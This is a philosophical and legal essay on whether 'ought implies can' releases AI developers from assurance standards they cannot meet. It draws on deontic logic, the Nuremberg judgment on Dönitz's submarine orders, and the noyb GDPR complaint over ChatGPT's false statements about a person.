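# "Ought implies can" and AI safety requirements that cannot be met

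## The principle, and two ways to read a safety requirement

"Ought implies can" is the principle in moral philosophy that a person has an obligation to do something only if they are able to do it. Philosophers have used it in arguments about free will, moral dilemmas, blame and excuses, and logicians have built it into formal systems for reasoning about duty. It bears on AI safety because a safety requirement for an advanced AI system may turn out to be one that no developer can meet. Suppose nobody can meet an assurance standard, meaning the level of evidence of safety that a developer must have before building or releasing a system. Some people may conclude that the requirement no longer binds anyone and developers may go ahead, while others may conclude that nobody may build the system. Both groups can accept the principle and agree that the standard is out of reach. Often they disagree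 about what developers were required to do.

### Kant and the Latin maxim

The principle is equivalent to its contrapositive, that if a person cannot do something, they have no obligation to do it. In symbols, O p means "it is obligatory that p", ◇p means "it is possible that p", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". The principle is then O p → ◇p, and its contrapositive is ¬◇p → ¬O p. McNamara (2010), in *A Puzzle Surrounding Kant's Law*, calls O p → ◇p Kant's Law.

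The idea is much older than Kant. The Roman jurist Celsus wrote *impossibilium nulla obligatio est*, "there is no obligation to do impossible things", and the compilers of Justinian's Digest, the sixth-century collection of Roman legal writing, placed the sentence among their general rules of law. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) traces the idea further back, to Aristotle. *Ought implies can*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, gives another Latin version, *ad impossibilia nemo tenetur* (nobody is bound to the impossible), as the motto of the main interpretation, on which an agent who cannot do what a duty commands may discharge the duty. The entry also notes that scholars dispute whether Kant held the principle.

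The principle is attributed to Kant because of a few remarks. In *Religion Within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* he wrote that "duty commands nothing but what we can do", and in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that the action to which an "ought" applies "must indeed be possible under natural conditions". Stern (2004), in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*, examined eleven such passages and found that Kant never argues for the principle or even discusses it. He also found that the sentence from the *Critique of Pure Reason*, which is quoted most often, is about something else in context.

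Stern's more interesting finding is that Kant first settles what the moral law commands and then infers what people can do. In Kant's example, a man under threat of death must decide whether to give false testimony. He judges that he ought to refuse and concludes that he *can*, however much he loves his life. Someone who wants to escape a requirement reasons the other way, from being unable to meet it to having no duty to meet it. Both inferences are valid, since "ought implies can" is equivalent to its contrapositive, but they start from different premises. A developer that reasons from its own inability has to establish that inability independently, and Kant's example is a reminder that people are quick to believe they are incapable.

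### Four readings of "can"

How much the principle excuses depends on what "can" means. Van Berkel and Lyon sort the candidates using STIT logic, a formal theory of choice whose name abbreviates "seeing to it that". (Their paper went online in 2026, but it thanks the reviewers of a 2020 conference.) They write [i]p for "agent i sees to it that p", which means that i's choice guarantees p whatever anyone else does. They formalise ten versions of the principle, eight of which come from four readings of "can":

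- Possibility (◇p): the thing must be able to come about. Someone tied to a chair has no duty to open the window now, although nothing in logic rules out an open window.
- Ability (◇[i]p): the agent must have a choice that guarantees the thing. A lunar eclipse is possible, but no person can bring one about, so no person has a duty to.
- Violability (◇¬p): the duty must be one that could go unfulfilled, as when a gust of wind shuts the window that someone ought to have open.
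- Control (◇[i]p and ◇[i]¬p): the agent must be able to guarantee the thing and also able to guarantee its opposite, like a person standing free at a window with a sound latch.

Defenders of the principle often combine these. In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, a leading defence, Vranas (2007) holds that a person is obligated to do only what they have both the ability and the opportunity to do. He argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, reasons for action correspond to potential actions, and potential actions correspond to ability plus opportunity. The person in the chair plausibly has the ability, because their arms work, but lacks the opportunity.

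Whether "can" means possibility or ability matters for AI safety requirements. Suppose developers had a duty to make a system safe, but none knew how to guarantee safety. A carelessly built system might still turn out harmless, so safety would be possible and the duty would stand on the possibility reading. On the ability reading the duty would not hold, because no choice open to the developer would secure the result. An assurance standard leaves less room for luck because it requires evidence of safety, and a developer is unlikely to get that evidence by chance if it does not know how to produce it.

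Van Berkel and Lyon's two remaining versions are much weaker. They hold only that if something is obligatory, it *ought to be* possible, or the agent ought to be able to do it. Van Berkel and Lyon connect this approach with the logician Jaakko Hintikka. On these versions alone, inability does not cancel a duty. If assurance is obligatory but impossible, the duty remains and the impossibility is a further problem. Most of the argument about safety requirements relies on one of the stronger versions, and so does the discussion below.

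### The argument for lapse

For an obligation to lapse is for it to stop binding, so that ignoring it is no longer wrong. The argument that an assurance standard lapses when nobody can meet it goes like this:

1. A developer has a duty to meet the assurance standard only if it can meet it.
2. No developer can meet it.
3. So no developer has a duty to meet it.
4. So a developer that builds without meeting it does nothing wrong.

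Premise 1 is the principle that "ought" implies "can", and it has critics. McNamara describes a debtor who owes ten dollars tonight and has just gambled away his last dime. He still seems to owe the money even though he cannot pay. There is a separate dispute over whether the principle holds when the agent's own earlier choices caused the inability. We grant premises 1 and 2 here, and statement 3 follows from them.

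Statement 4 does not follow from statement 3 alone. Stern thinks the most plausible argument for the principle starts from the claim that it is wrong to blame people for what they cannot control. He accepts this claim, but points out that it establishes only that *blame* implies "can", since a person may escape blame for an act that was nonetheless wrong. The argument does not even clear the developer of blame, because the developer can control whether it builds, even though it cannot control whether assurance is available.

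The other way to read a safety requirement is to lay out the options. Imagine a company with a finished design for a new AI system. Its assurance standard requires evidence that the system will accept correction from its operators in every situation it is likely to meet, and no existing testing method yields such evidence. The company can refrain from building the system or build it without assurance. If assurance were available, it could also build the system with assurance.

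| Option | Open to the company? | Satisfies "assure it"? | Satisfies "either do not build, or assure it"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Build with assurance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Build without assurance | Yes | No | No |

The last two column headings name two ways to read the same safety requirement. A direct requirement is a duty to achieve something outright, such as "assure it" or "make the system safe". A conditional requirement is a duty of the form "do not build unless it is safe", which a developer can satisfy by not building.

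Let b stand for "the company builds" and a for "the company builds with assurance". The direct requirement is O a. Since a is impossible, the contrapositive of "ought implies can" gives ¬O a, and the duty lapses. The argument for lapse is right so far.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, in which something is permissible exactly when its opposite is not obligatory. So ¬O a means that it is permissible for the company not to build with assurance. The company can do that either by building without assurance or by refraining from building. O a can therefore lapse while building without assurance remains strictly prohibited. Statement 4 follows only if the direct requirement was the only one and no such prohibition was ever in force.

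Read directly, "assure it" would be a strange requirement for a system that does not exist yet, because it would oblige the company to build one. In standard deontic logic (the best-known formal logic of duty), whatever an obligatory thing logically entails is also obligatory. Building with assurance (a) entails building (b), so O a entails O b. A regulator who wants to stop unsafe systems presumably does not mean to order anyone to build a system. The direct reading makes better sense where the system already exists, or where everyone takes for granted that it will.

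The conditional requirement is O(¬b ∨ a), with ∨ for "or". Once a is impossible, "¬b ∨ a" can be true only if ¬b is true, so the requirement becomes equivalent to O ¬b, "do not build". The company can refrain from building, so the principle does not release it from the requirement. It matters little which reading of "can" one prefers, because not building is possible, the company can guarantee it, the company can violate the requirement by building, and the choice is under the company's control.

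Standard deontic logic treats *provably* equivalent things as equally obligatory, but this rule does not justify replacing "¬b ∨ a" with "¬b", because the impossibility of assurance is a fact about testing methods and cannot be proved from logic alone. The replacement requires the further assumption that duties concern only the outcomes open at the moment. Van Berkel and Lyon note that traditional STIT logic makes this assumption and that their own more general framework does not. Rejecting the assumption makes little difference, because "¬b ∨ a" is logically equivalent to ¬(b ∧ ¬a), where ∧ means "and", and so forbids building without assurance. Building without assurance was wrong before anyone learned that assurance was impossible, and that discovery gives no reason to think it has become acceptable. Since building with assurance is impossible and building without it is wrong, the remaining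 option is not to build.

This is not specific to AI. When a play sells out, a person without a ticket cannot get one and so has no duty to get one, but they still may not enter without one.

### Two ways the conditional requirement could still fail

The principle leaves the conditional requirement in place because the developer can refrain, but that may not always be possible. If a developer has already published a system and thousands of people hold copies, the developer can no longer keep it private. If ¬b and a are both impossible, so is "¬b ∨ a", and the principle then removes the conditional requirement just as it removed the direct one. An argument of this kind has to show that the agent who has the duty cannot refrain. It is not enough to show that somebody else will build a similar system, because a company may be able to guarantee that it will not build one without being able to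 guarantee that nobody will.

A duty to build would conflict with the conditional requirement. Suppose the company ought to build (O b), because people badly need what the system would do for them. "Either do not build, or assure it" is logically the same as "if you build, assure it", so the conditional requirement is O(b → a). By an axiom of standard deontic logic, if a conditional is obligatory and its first half is obligatory, so is its second half. The two duties together therefore imply O a, which is the direct requirement. But a is impossible, so by the principle O a is false, and the company cannot have both duties.

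"Ought implies can" does not determine which duty lapses. Someone who thinks the safety requirement lapses has to say that the duty to build outweighs it, and someone who thinks the company must not build has to say that the duty to build is outweighed or never existed. Whether anyone has a duty to build advanced AI is a substantive moral question, and the principle provides no evidence that anyone does.

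It is also not obvious that one of the two duties must vanish. Standard deontic logic rules out conflicts with an axiom that if p is obligatory, ¬p is not. It also excludes duties to do what is logically impossible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collapse of Conflicts into Impossible Obligations* derives this from the axiom. In the Encyclopedia's example, Romeo has solemnly promised Juliet to square the circle, and few readers will think that he now has a duty to do it. Conflicts between duties are harder to rule out. Van Berkel and Lyon mention E. J. Lemmon, who rejected the ban on them because he thought that real moral dilemmas exist. Vranas's version of the principle concerns *pro tanto* obligations, which count in favour of an act but can be overridden by weightier considerations. A pro tanto duty to build and a pro tanto duty not to build without assurance each satisfy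 this principle, because the company can fulfil either one considered alone. The question is then how much each duty weighs, and answering it requires facts about benefits and dangers, on which a principle about ability has no bearing.

### What a developer may mean by "cannot"

Everything so far has assumed premise 2, that no developer can meet the standard. In practice, "cannot" covers several situations, which differ in whether there is any inability at all and, if so, how long it lasts and whose it is. Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* quotes a moderate definition by Ishtiyaque Haji (2002), which requires that the agent have the opportunity to do the thing, that they be physically and psychologically able to do it, and that it not be strictly out of their control. Van Berkel and Lyon list general ability, present ability,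 potential ability, learnability, know-how and technical skill among the things philosophers have meant by "can".

The strongest claim is that meeting the standard is physically or logically impossible, for anyone, ever. If that is true, a direct requirement lapses for good, and a conditional requirement becomes a permanent ban. A claim with such large consequences needs a proof or something close to one, and the proof has to concern the standard actually in force. For example, a theorem that no test can certify a system's behaviour in *every* situation does not rule out a test that can certify it in the situations the system is likely to meet.

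Much more often, the standard cannot be met yet because the method of assurance does not exist, though researchers may find one. Van Berkel and Lyon's obligations hold at a particular moment and can change from one moment to the next, which fits this case. The direct requirement lapses for now and may return. The conditional requirement amounts to "do not build yet", which is much less drastic than a permanent ban. There may also be a duty to work on the missing method, separate from the duty to have it, and a developer can start on that work today.

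"Not possible in time" sounds similar, but the inability depends on a deadline. If gathering the evidence takes three years and the company plans to release in six months, the company can meet either the standard or the date, but not both. If the company chose the date, it can choose another, so "ought implies can" does not excuse it from the standard. If something outside the company fixed the date, such as an emergency that the system would relieve, the company's real argument is that there is a duty to build the system by then, and it should make that argument explicitly.

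Some developers will mean that assurance is too expensive. This is not inability in any of the four senses above, because a developer that could provide assurance at a ruinous price is still able to provide it. Van Berkel and Lyon observe that the principle appeals partly because it spares people strenuous and over-demanding duties. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Stern criticises, went further and held that moral norms have to fit the limits of human intelligence and will. But a limit on how much morality may demand is a claim about fairness, which depends partly on who bears the danger if the developer saves the money. The expense of assurance also counts only against the duty to assure, not the duty to refrain. Refraining may cost a great deal too, for instance in lost revenue, but that needs a separate argument.

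A developer may also describe unwillingness as inability, by saying that the board would never agree or the investors would not accept it. W. D. Falk defended a philosophical version of this idea. He argued that "I ought" implies "I can", and that "I can" implies having at least some motivation to act, so an obligation requires a motive. William Frankena replied that the principle is too weak to support this conclusion. He was surely right about cases like the board's. If not wanting to do something were a way of being unable to do it, people could cancel their duties by ceasing to care about them. Compulsion is a harder case, and Haji's condition of psychological ability allows for it, but a board that votes against a delay is not acting under compulsion.

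Finally, what a developer can do may depend on what others do. No single company can make the whole industry refrain from building a system, so on the ability reading no single company has a duty to achieve that. Each company can still refrain from building the system itself. A company that says stopping alone would be useless may be right about the consequences, but it concedes that it can stop. Two further questions are what the companies could do together, and whether a group of companies with no shared way of making decisions can have a duty at all.

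## The submarine commanders who could not rescue survivors

In 1946 the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg had to rule, among other charges, on whether Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 London Protocol, a treaty that set safety requirements for sinking merchant ships. Dönitz had commanded Germany's submarines, the U-boats, from the start of the Second World War. He took over the whole navy in January 1943 and succeeded Hitler as head of state in the war's last days. Part of his defence was that submarines could not safely do what the treaty required.

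### The rule and the orders

The Protocol repeated a rule from the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which Hansard (1935), the record of British parliamentary debates, prints in full. A warship, "whether surface vessel or submarine", may not sink a merchant ship "without having first placed passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety". Lifeboats count as a place of safety only when land, or another vessel that can take people aboard, is near enough to make them safe in the existing sea and weather. The rule has exceptions for ships that persistently refuse to stop or actively resist visit or search.

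The governments that made this rule knew that submarines were badly suited to it. Mallison and Mallison, in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, quote Lord Lee, who spoke for Britain at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. Lee said that a submarine's construction made it impossible to use one to rescue even women and children from a sinking ship. He wanted to abolish submarines, but the other delegations wanted to keep them. The American delegate Elihu Root therefore drafted a rule that a submarine unable to follow the normal procedure had to "desist from attack" and let the merchant ship go. The treaty containing Root's sentence never took effect because France did not ratify it, and the sentence does not appear in the 1930 text.

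Germany acceded to the Protocol in 1936, and its submarines began the war under regulations that incorporated the rule. On 17 October 1939, however, Dönitz ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships, and from January 1940 the orders extended to neutral ships in certain waters. Around December 1939 he also issued Standing Order 154, which told crews not to pick up survivors or worry about the ship's boats, and added: "Weather conditions and the distance to land play no part." Under the Protocol, the safety of a lifeboat depends partly on both. The Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* quotes the order in a report by three American naval officers who attended the trial. Dönitz testified that it applied only to submarines fighting close to the English coast and that he had dropped it by November 1940.

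The more famous order followed a rescue. On 12 September 1942 the submarine U-156 sank the British liner *Laconia* off West Africa. According to Bennett's *The 1942 Laconia Order* (2011), the ship carried 1,800 Italian prisoners of war, 80 civilians and 428 British and Polish soldiers. The submarine's captain, Werner Hartenstein, broadcast a call for help and promised not to attack any ship that came. Dönitz sent other submarines, whose crews took hundreds of people aboard and towed lifeboats. On 16 September an American bomber attacked U-156 although the submarine's crew was displaying a red cross flag, and the next day an aircraft attacked a second submarine. Dönitz then ordered that "no attempt of any kind must be made at rescuing members of ships sunk", and specifically forbade righting capsized lifeboats and handing over food and water.

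### The defence

Dönitz's counsel, the German naval judge Otto Kranzbühler, argued in his closing speech that every navy puts its own vessel and task ahead of rescuing survivors (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Transcript for IMT*, 1946). He said a crew had a duty to help only if helping would neither endanger the boat nor interfere with the mission. Submarines met these conditions less often than other ships because they were unusually vulnerable to hits, had no room for passengers, and carried limited food, water and fuel.

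Aircraft had made rescue much more dangerous. A submarine with a clear deck needed at least a minute to dive, and an aircraft covered about 6,000 metres in that time, so a crew busy with lifeboats would probably notice an aircraft too late. In testimony held by the Nuremberg Trials Project, Dönitz said that Germany had been losing two to five U-boats a month, and that this rose to between eight and fourteen from July 1942. Kranzbühler argued that survivors were better off in a lifeboat than aboard a U-boat, which had at least an even chance of not returning.

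Bennett went through British and American records of survivors' encounters with U-boats and found that many crews went on helping after the *Laconia* order. In October 1942 the crew of U-125 gave eight gallons of water to a lifeboat. In November the crew of U-172 took 19 people aboard while their boat was checked and bailed out. This help did not put anybody in a "place of safety" as the Protocol defines it, but it suggests that stopping to help was dangerous rather than impossible. Kranzbühler explained that Dönitz had worded the order to stop commanders from judging the danger case by case. The order therefore forbade rescue even when a commander could have managed it, and inability cannot justify that part of it.

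Kranzbühler's main legal argument was that the German navy had obeyed the Protocol for every ship entitled to its protection, not that rescue was impossible. He claimed that armed ships, ships in convoy and ships in declared war zones were not entitled to that protection. Sinking them was ordinary combat, he said, and the only duty to their crews came from an older and weaker rule, discussed below.

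### The Tribunal's answer

In their judgment, which the history website PHDN reproduces, the judges summed up the defence argument and replied, "This may be so, but the Protocol is explicit", without deciding whether rescue was possible. They said that under the Protocol's terms a commander who cannot rescue may not sink a merchant vessel and "should allow it to pass harmless before his periscope".

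This reply treats the rule as a conditional requirement, of the same form as "do not build unless it is safe". Let s stand for "the commander sinks the ship" and r for "the commander first puts everyone aboard in a place of safety". The reasoning then goes:

1. The Protocol forbids sinking without prior rescue. In symbols this is O ¬(s ∧ ¬r), which is equivalent to O(¬s ∨ r): either do not sink the ship, or rescue first.
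2. Suppose, as the defence claimed, that r is impossible.
3. The only way left to satisfy "¬s ∨ r" is ¬s, not sinking the ship.
4. The commander can do that, by not firing.
5. So "ought implies can" does not release him, and he must let the ship go.

The judges did not mention the principle, but their argument works even if it is true and the defence was right about aircraft. The commander was in the same position as the company that can refrain from building or build without assurance, but cannot build with it.

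Step 4 is a factual claim, and Kranzbühler himself supplied the best evidence for it. Earlier in the speech, also in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, he said that outside the declared zones the naval command had given up attacking neutral merchant ships because enemy air surveillance made stopping and searching them too dangerous. There the navy reasoned as the Tribunal said it should, leaving the ships alone because its submarines could not follow the procedure.

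The appeal to the submarine's own safety does not answer this argument either, because a submarine that lets a merchant ship pass is normally at least as safe as one that attacks it. Its commander gives up only the sinking. The defence therefore depended on its other condition, that rescue must not interfere with the mission, which concerns how much of the mission a rescue would sacrifice.

A direct duty to rescue works differently. Naval law had one in a Hague Convention of 1907, the older and weaker rule on which Kranzbühler relied, which required both sides to search for the shipwrecked after an encounter as far as military interests permitted. A British military court in Hamburg considered such a duty in October 1946, in the *Trial of Karl-Heinz Moehle*, an officer who had briefed U-boat commanders on the *Laconia* order. The Judge Advocate, who advised the court on law, told its members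 that a commander who had to choose between saving life and saving his ship must save his ship. An order not to rescue because rescue was dangerous would have been legal. The court convicted Moehle because it found that he had passed the order on as an order to kill survivors, which an inability to rescue them could not excuse.

The two duties can apply to the same sinking. Suppose a commander torpedoes a merchant ship that the Protocol protects, surfaces to help, and dives when an aircraft appears. He has not broken the duty to search afterwards, because he could not do so safely, but he broke the Protocol by sinking the ship when he could not first get its crew to safety.

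The judges held that the evidence did not prove that Dönitz had deliberately ordered the killing of survivors, though they thought his ambiguous orders deserved "the strongest censure". They also held that his orders proved a violation of the Protocol because they forbade rescue. Mallison and Mallison write that the Tribunal did not find him guilty of violating the rescue provisions through the *Laconia* order, which is right only about killing.

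### What weakens the precedent

The judges' reasoning covers fewer ships than it first seems to. They were "not prepared to hold Dönitz guilty" over attacks on British armed merchant ships. According to the text on PHDN, the British Admiralty had armed its merchant vessels, given many of them armed escorts, told them to report the position of any submarine they sighted, and announced on 1 October 1939 that the vessels had orders to ram submarines if possible. These facts concern which ships the rule protected, not whether a submarine could rescue anyone. Mallison and Mallison point out that the lawyers who drafted the 1930 text had put on record that "merchant vessel" did not include a vessel taking part in hostilities.

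That left mainly the neutral ships that German submarines sank in the declared zones. The Tribunal held that these sinkings violated the Protocol, because governments had known about such zones from the First World War and had made no exception for them. Mallison and Mallison reply that this silence is equally consistent with the zones being lawful. They also argue that the neutral ships in the Atlantic zones were by then part of the Allied war effort, many of them sailing in Allied convoys, and that the Tribunal convicted Dönitz on a factual mistake. They may be right, but the mistake would be about which ships the Protocol covered. The Protocol would still forbid a commander to sink any ship it did cover if he could not rescue the people aboard.

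Kranzbühler obtained written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, wartime commander of the US Pacific Fleet. Nimitz stated that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. He added that American submarines generally did not rescue enemy survivors if doing so meant unusual additional danger or kept the submarine from its mission. Kranzbühler claimed the same two conditions for the German navy. The judges also cited a British Admiralty order, announced on 8 May 1940, to sink all vessels in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

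In view of these facts, the judges stated that Dönitz's sentence "is not assessed on the ground of his breaches" of the law of submarine warfare. He received ten years in prison, none of it for those breaches. The judges still called his acts breaches and did not withdraw the finding of guilt. The facts they singled out in withholding punishment were about what the British and American navies had done, and they did not give inability as a reason. Some readers nevertheless conclude that the Tribunal in effect accepted his defence. Harbin, a US Navy lawyer, writes in *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”* that violating the Protocol became "an unpunishable offense".

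### Whether general breach cancels a duty

By the end of the war all the main naval powers had fought at sea in ways that the Protocol, read literally, forbade. Treaties and customs can lapse through common practice, but the belligerents did not behave as if this rule had. Germany defended its measures as retaliation for British breaches, and Britain announced retaliatory measures in November 1939 on the ground that Germany had violated the Protocol. In January 1940 Germany authorised sinkings without warning where it could pretend that a mine had done the damage. Kranzbühler explained the disguise as a way of misleading the enemy and avoiding quarrels with neutral states, which would hardly have quarrelled over a rule that everyone thought had lapsed.

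The rule also formally remained in force after the war. *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), an entry on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu, lists 53 parties and marks the Protocol as in force. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's treaty register entry, *Proces-Verbale relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* (1936), also marks it as in force. Harbin adds that the United States is still bound by the Protocol and that the San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare by legal and naval experts, repeats the rule.

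Wartime practice seems to have narrowed the rule. Mallison and Mallison stress that Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States all came to treat merchant ships that served a war effort as lawful targets. The US Navy's current handbook, as Harbin reports it, goes further. Its list of special circumstances includes the case where the enemy has integrated its merchant shipping into the war effort and following the Protocol would put the submarine in imminent danger or prevent it from accomplishing its mission. This adds an exception for inability, and one for military disadvantage, that the 1936 text lacks.

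Another explanation is that the rule was never practicable. The American officers who watched the trial wrote that the treaty had "made effective submarine warfare against commerce impossible", and Bennett thinks that obeying it took away the submarine's advantages as a weapon. Both points are persuasive, but they concern how useful submarines were. A rule that makes an activity pointless can still be easy to obey, because people can avoid the activity. Some of the governments concerned might not have minded giving up submarines. In 1935 the First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, told the Commons that both Britain and Germany favoured abolishing them.

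Harbin objects that impractical and operationally unrealistic rules undermine the rule of law. This is a serious argument for changing the Protocol. If every navy can be expected to break a rule in any large war, keeping it in force may weaken respect for the rules that navies do follow. Aneurin Bevan, a Labour member, raised this worry in the same 1935 exchange when he asked whether a nation on the verge of defeat would stick to the convention if it could win by violating it. Eyres Monsell answered that this was a "policy of despair" and that no treaty could be made with anyone on that basis. But Bevan was asking about a nation tempted to break the rule, which is different from one unable to keep it.

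The simplest explanation fits the evidence best: nobody enforced the rule evenly. Two of the powers that judged Dönitz had navies that had fought in similar ways, and the judges chose not to punish him for how his submarines fought. This is a good reason to doubt that the Tribunal was fair, but it does little to show that the sinkings were permissible.

The one better argument that the duty lapsed is that it was reciprocal. On this view each side owed restraint only while the other showed it, much as a developer might say that it need not hold back while its rivals will not. Some duties plainly work this way. Germany had made the argument harder for itself in 1935 by accepting the rules "irrespective of whether they are adhered to by all other Powers", though this was a statement about signing the treaty and may not cover obeying it in war. Reciprocity also cannot justify attacks on neutral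 crews whose governments had broken no rules. In any case, it is not an argument from inability, because a commander released from the duty by his enemy's breach could still let the ship pass, even though he would no longer have to.

### The cost of letting a ship pass

The Tribunal never asked what Germany would have lost by holding fire. In the part of the judgment on Dönitz's career (PHDN), the judges observed that submarines did almost all the real damage the German navy inflicted. If aircraft had made rescue impossible across the Atlantic, obeying the Protocol meant giving up attacks on protected ships there. A captain who held fire might also have been disobeying orders, whereas Dönitz could have changed the orders.

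In the German case, the military disadvantage of obeying the rule seems to matter little. The Tribunal also convicted Dönitz of waging aggressive war, and a side with no right to fight cannot complain that a rule hinders its fighting. An American captain in the Pacific is a harder case. His country was responding to an attack, and many people would say that it had a duty to cut off Japan's supplies. The Tribunal's inference applies to him too, since he could also have let a protected ship pass. But if he had a duty to sink the ship, it conflicted with his duty to spare it, and somebody had to weigh the crew's lives against the war. A lawyer may answer that governments did this weighing when they drafted the rule. Mallison and Mallison make this point about the ban on killing survivors, where the law had already taken military necessity into account. When governments drafted the rule on sinking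 in 1930, they certainly knew that submarines were poor rescuers, though they may not have foreseen what aircraft would do. The judges set all this aside because the text had no exception for military disadvantage.

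## ChatGPT and the legal duty to be accurate about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, contains a requirement that OpenAI may be unable to meet while it offers its chatbot ChatGPT. Organisations that handle information about people must keep it accurate, but ChatGPT sometimes produces false statements about real people. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb (short for "none of your business") complained to Austria's data protection authority because OpenAI had reportedly said it could not correct one such statement.

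### The wrong date of birth

The complaint concerned an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong birthday for him instead of answering that it did not have the information. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to disclose what data it held about him.

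Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The organisation responsible must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what it uses the data for. Article 16 gives people a right to "rectification", which means having false data about them corrected. Article 15 gives them a right of access to the data an organisation holds on them and to information about where the data came from.

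The language model behind ChatGPT produces text by predicting likely next words from patterns in its training data. It has no entry for Schrems's birthday that an employee could look up and change. OpenAI reportedly answered that it could filter or block responses to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but that this would block everything about him. According to noyb, OpenAI also said that such a block would infringe its freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed, since he was a public figure.

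General accuracy may be out of reach for now, because nobody knows how to guarantee that everything a chatbot produces about people is true. On correction, OpenAI made the narrower claim that it could not change one fact and leave the rest. But Article 5 refers to erasing *or* correcting inaccurate data, and by its own account OpenAI could have blocked the data, which is close to erasing it. It objected that blocking would deprive the public of too much, which is an argument about competing rights, not inability. On access, noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf said that keeping records of the training data is clearly possible. If she is right, OpenAI could at least have told Schrems something about the sources.

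### No accuracy, no use

De Graaf argued that a chatbot that falls short on accuracy or transparency "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". This treats accuracy as a conditional requirement, like "do not build unless it is safe", and the structure of the GDPR supports her. Its duties fall on organisations that process personal data, and a company that generates no statements about people has no duty to make such statements accurate. OpenAI can refrain from generating them, so "ought implies can" does not release it from the duty to be accurate.

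The noyb complaint is weaker on how much accuracy the law requires. It cited a *New York Times* report that chatbots invent information between 3 and 27 percent of the time. Those rates are bad, but Article 5 requires reasonable steps, and even telephone directories contain some mistakes, so OpenAI's inability to guarantee accuracy is not enough to put it in breach. The complaint is much stronger on the single error, because OpenAI did not correct the date after Schrems pointed out the mistake, even though it did not dispute that the date was wrong.

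It is also unclear how much OpenAI would have to give up. The filter it described works on prompts such as a person's name, but people come up in chatbot conversations in many other ways, such as when a user asks who runs a local school. If no filter can reliably separate statements about people from everything else, the only sure way to stop generating them is to withdraw the chatbot. OpenAI could do that, but it is far more drastic than de Graaf's sentence suggests. noyb asked the Austrian authority only for an investigation, an order to answer the access request and bring the processing into line with the GDPR, and a fine.

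### Reading the duty to fit the technology

Christakis (2024), in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR*, takes a different view. Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that applying the accuracy duty to language models in its traditional sense "may be neither feasible nor appropriate". ("Hallucinations" are false but plausible statements that an AI system produces.)

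"Not feasible" and "not appropriate" are separate objections. Infeasibility alone does not answer noyb, because OpenAI could still decline to produce the statements. The objection that the duty is inappropriate is stronger, because it concerns what the law requires. Christakis points out that the accuracy principle has traditionally dealt with data that organisations collect and store about people. A company can open a customer file and correct an entry, but a language model has no such file.

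Christakis relies on a discussion paper that Hamburg's data protection authority published in July 2024. The authority argued that a language model contains no personal data, because training converts text into numerical fragments and the relationships between them. On this view, people cannot demand access to the model's data or correction of them. They can still make these demands about the inputs and outputs of the whole system, which includes the user interface and filters as well as the model. Christakis welcomes this because a company could comply by working on training data, prompts and outputs.

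Critics reply that if a model outputs a person's birth date, it must contain that date, at least when the date is widely available online, as Donald Trump's is. The French authority and the joint conference of German authorities seem to favour deciding case by case whether a model contains personal data. Christakis thinks the question is still open, and his discussions with data scientists suggest to him that some models may contain such data and others may not.

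Whether OpenAI can meet the duty depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. If the data are only in the outputs, as on the Hamburg reading, OpenAI can comply by stopping the false date from reaching anyone. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb argues that the GDPR covers internal data just as much as data that users see, and that nobody can be sure a falsehood is gone unless the company retrains the entire model. That reading makes the duty harder to meet, and so makes OpenAI's claim that it cannot comply more believable. The claim is weaker on the Hamburg reading, since OpenAI says it can block outputs.

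In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen and Per Meyerdierks ask whether a false statement about an identifiable person is personal data in the first place. They say it depends on whether the statement looks factual or fictional. A date of birth given in reply to a question about someone's birthday plainly looks factual.

Christakis also favours the UK Information Commissioner's Office's approach, which would let the required accuracy depend on purpose and context, and he stresses telling users about the limits. Tying accuracy to purpose makes sense for a program that writes stories, but it is less convincing for a general chatbot, whose users choose the purpose themselves and often ask for facts. Christakis concedes that the industry's current measures may not be enough. He wants policymakers to avoid "binary decisions" and to keep improving both the technology and its safeguards.

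### What authorities have said about impossibility

The most direct official statement comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities. It set up a ChatGPT taskforce in 2023. In the taskforce's May 2024 report, the EDPB (2024) stated that companies processing personal data with large language models must take all necessary steps to comply fully with the GDPR, and that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance".

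This would contradict "ought implies can" if it were read as a direct requirement. The taskforce's reasoning points to the conditional reading. It referred to data protection by design, the rule that an organisation must take the law's requirements into account both when it decides how to process data and while it does so. When deciding, the organisation can still choose another method or not process the data at all. Impossibility is then no excuse, because the company went ahead with a method that could not comply.

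The taskforce was less severe on accuracy itself. According to the Irish law firm William Fry, the report accepted that the data was processed to train ChatGPT and not necessarily to give accurate information, and held that OpenAI must tell users how unreliable the output is. Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024) quotes the taskforce's finding that such measures help people avoid misreading the output but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

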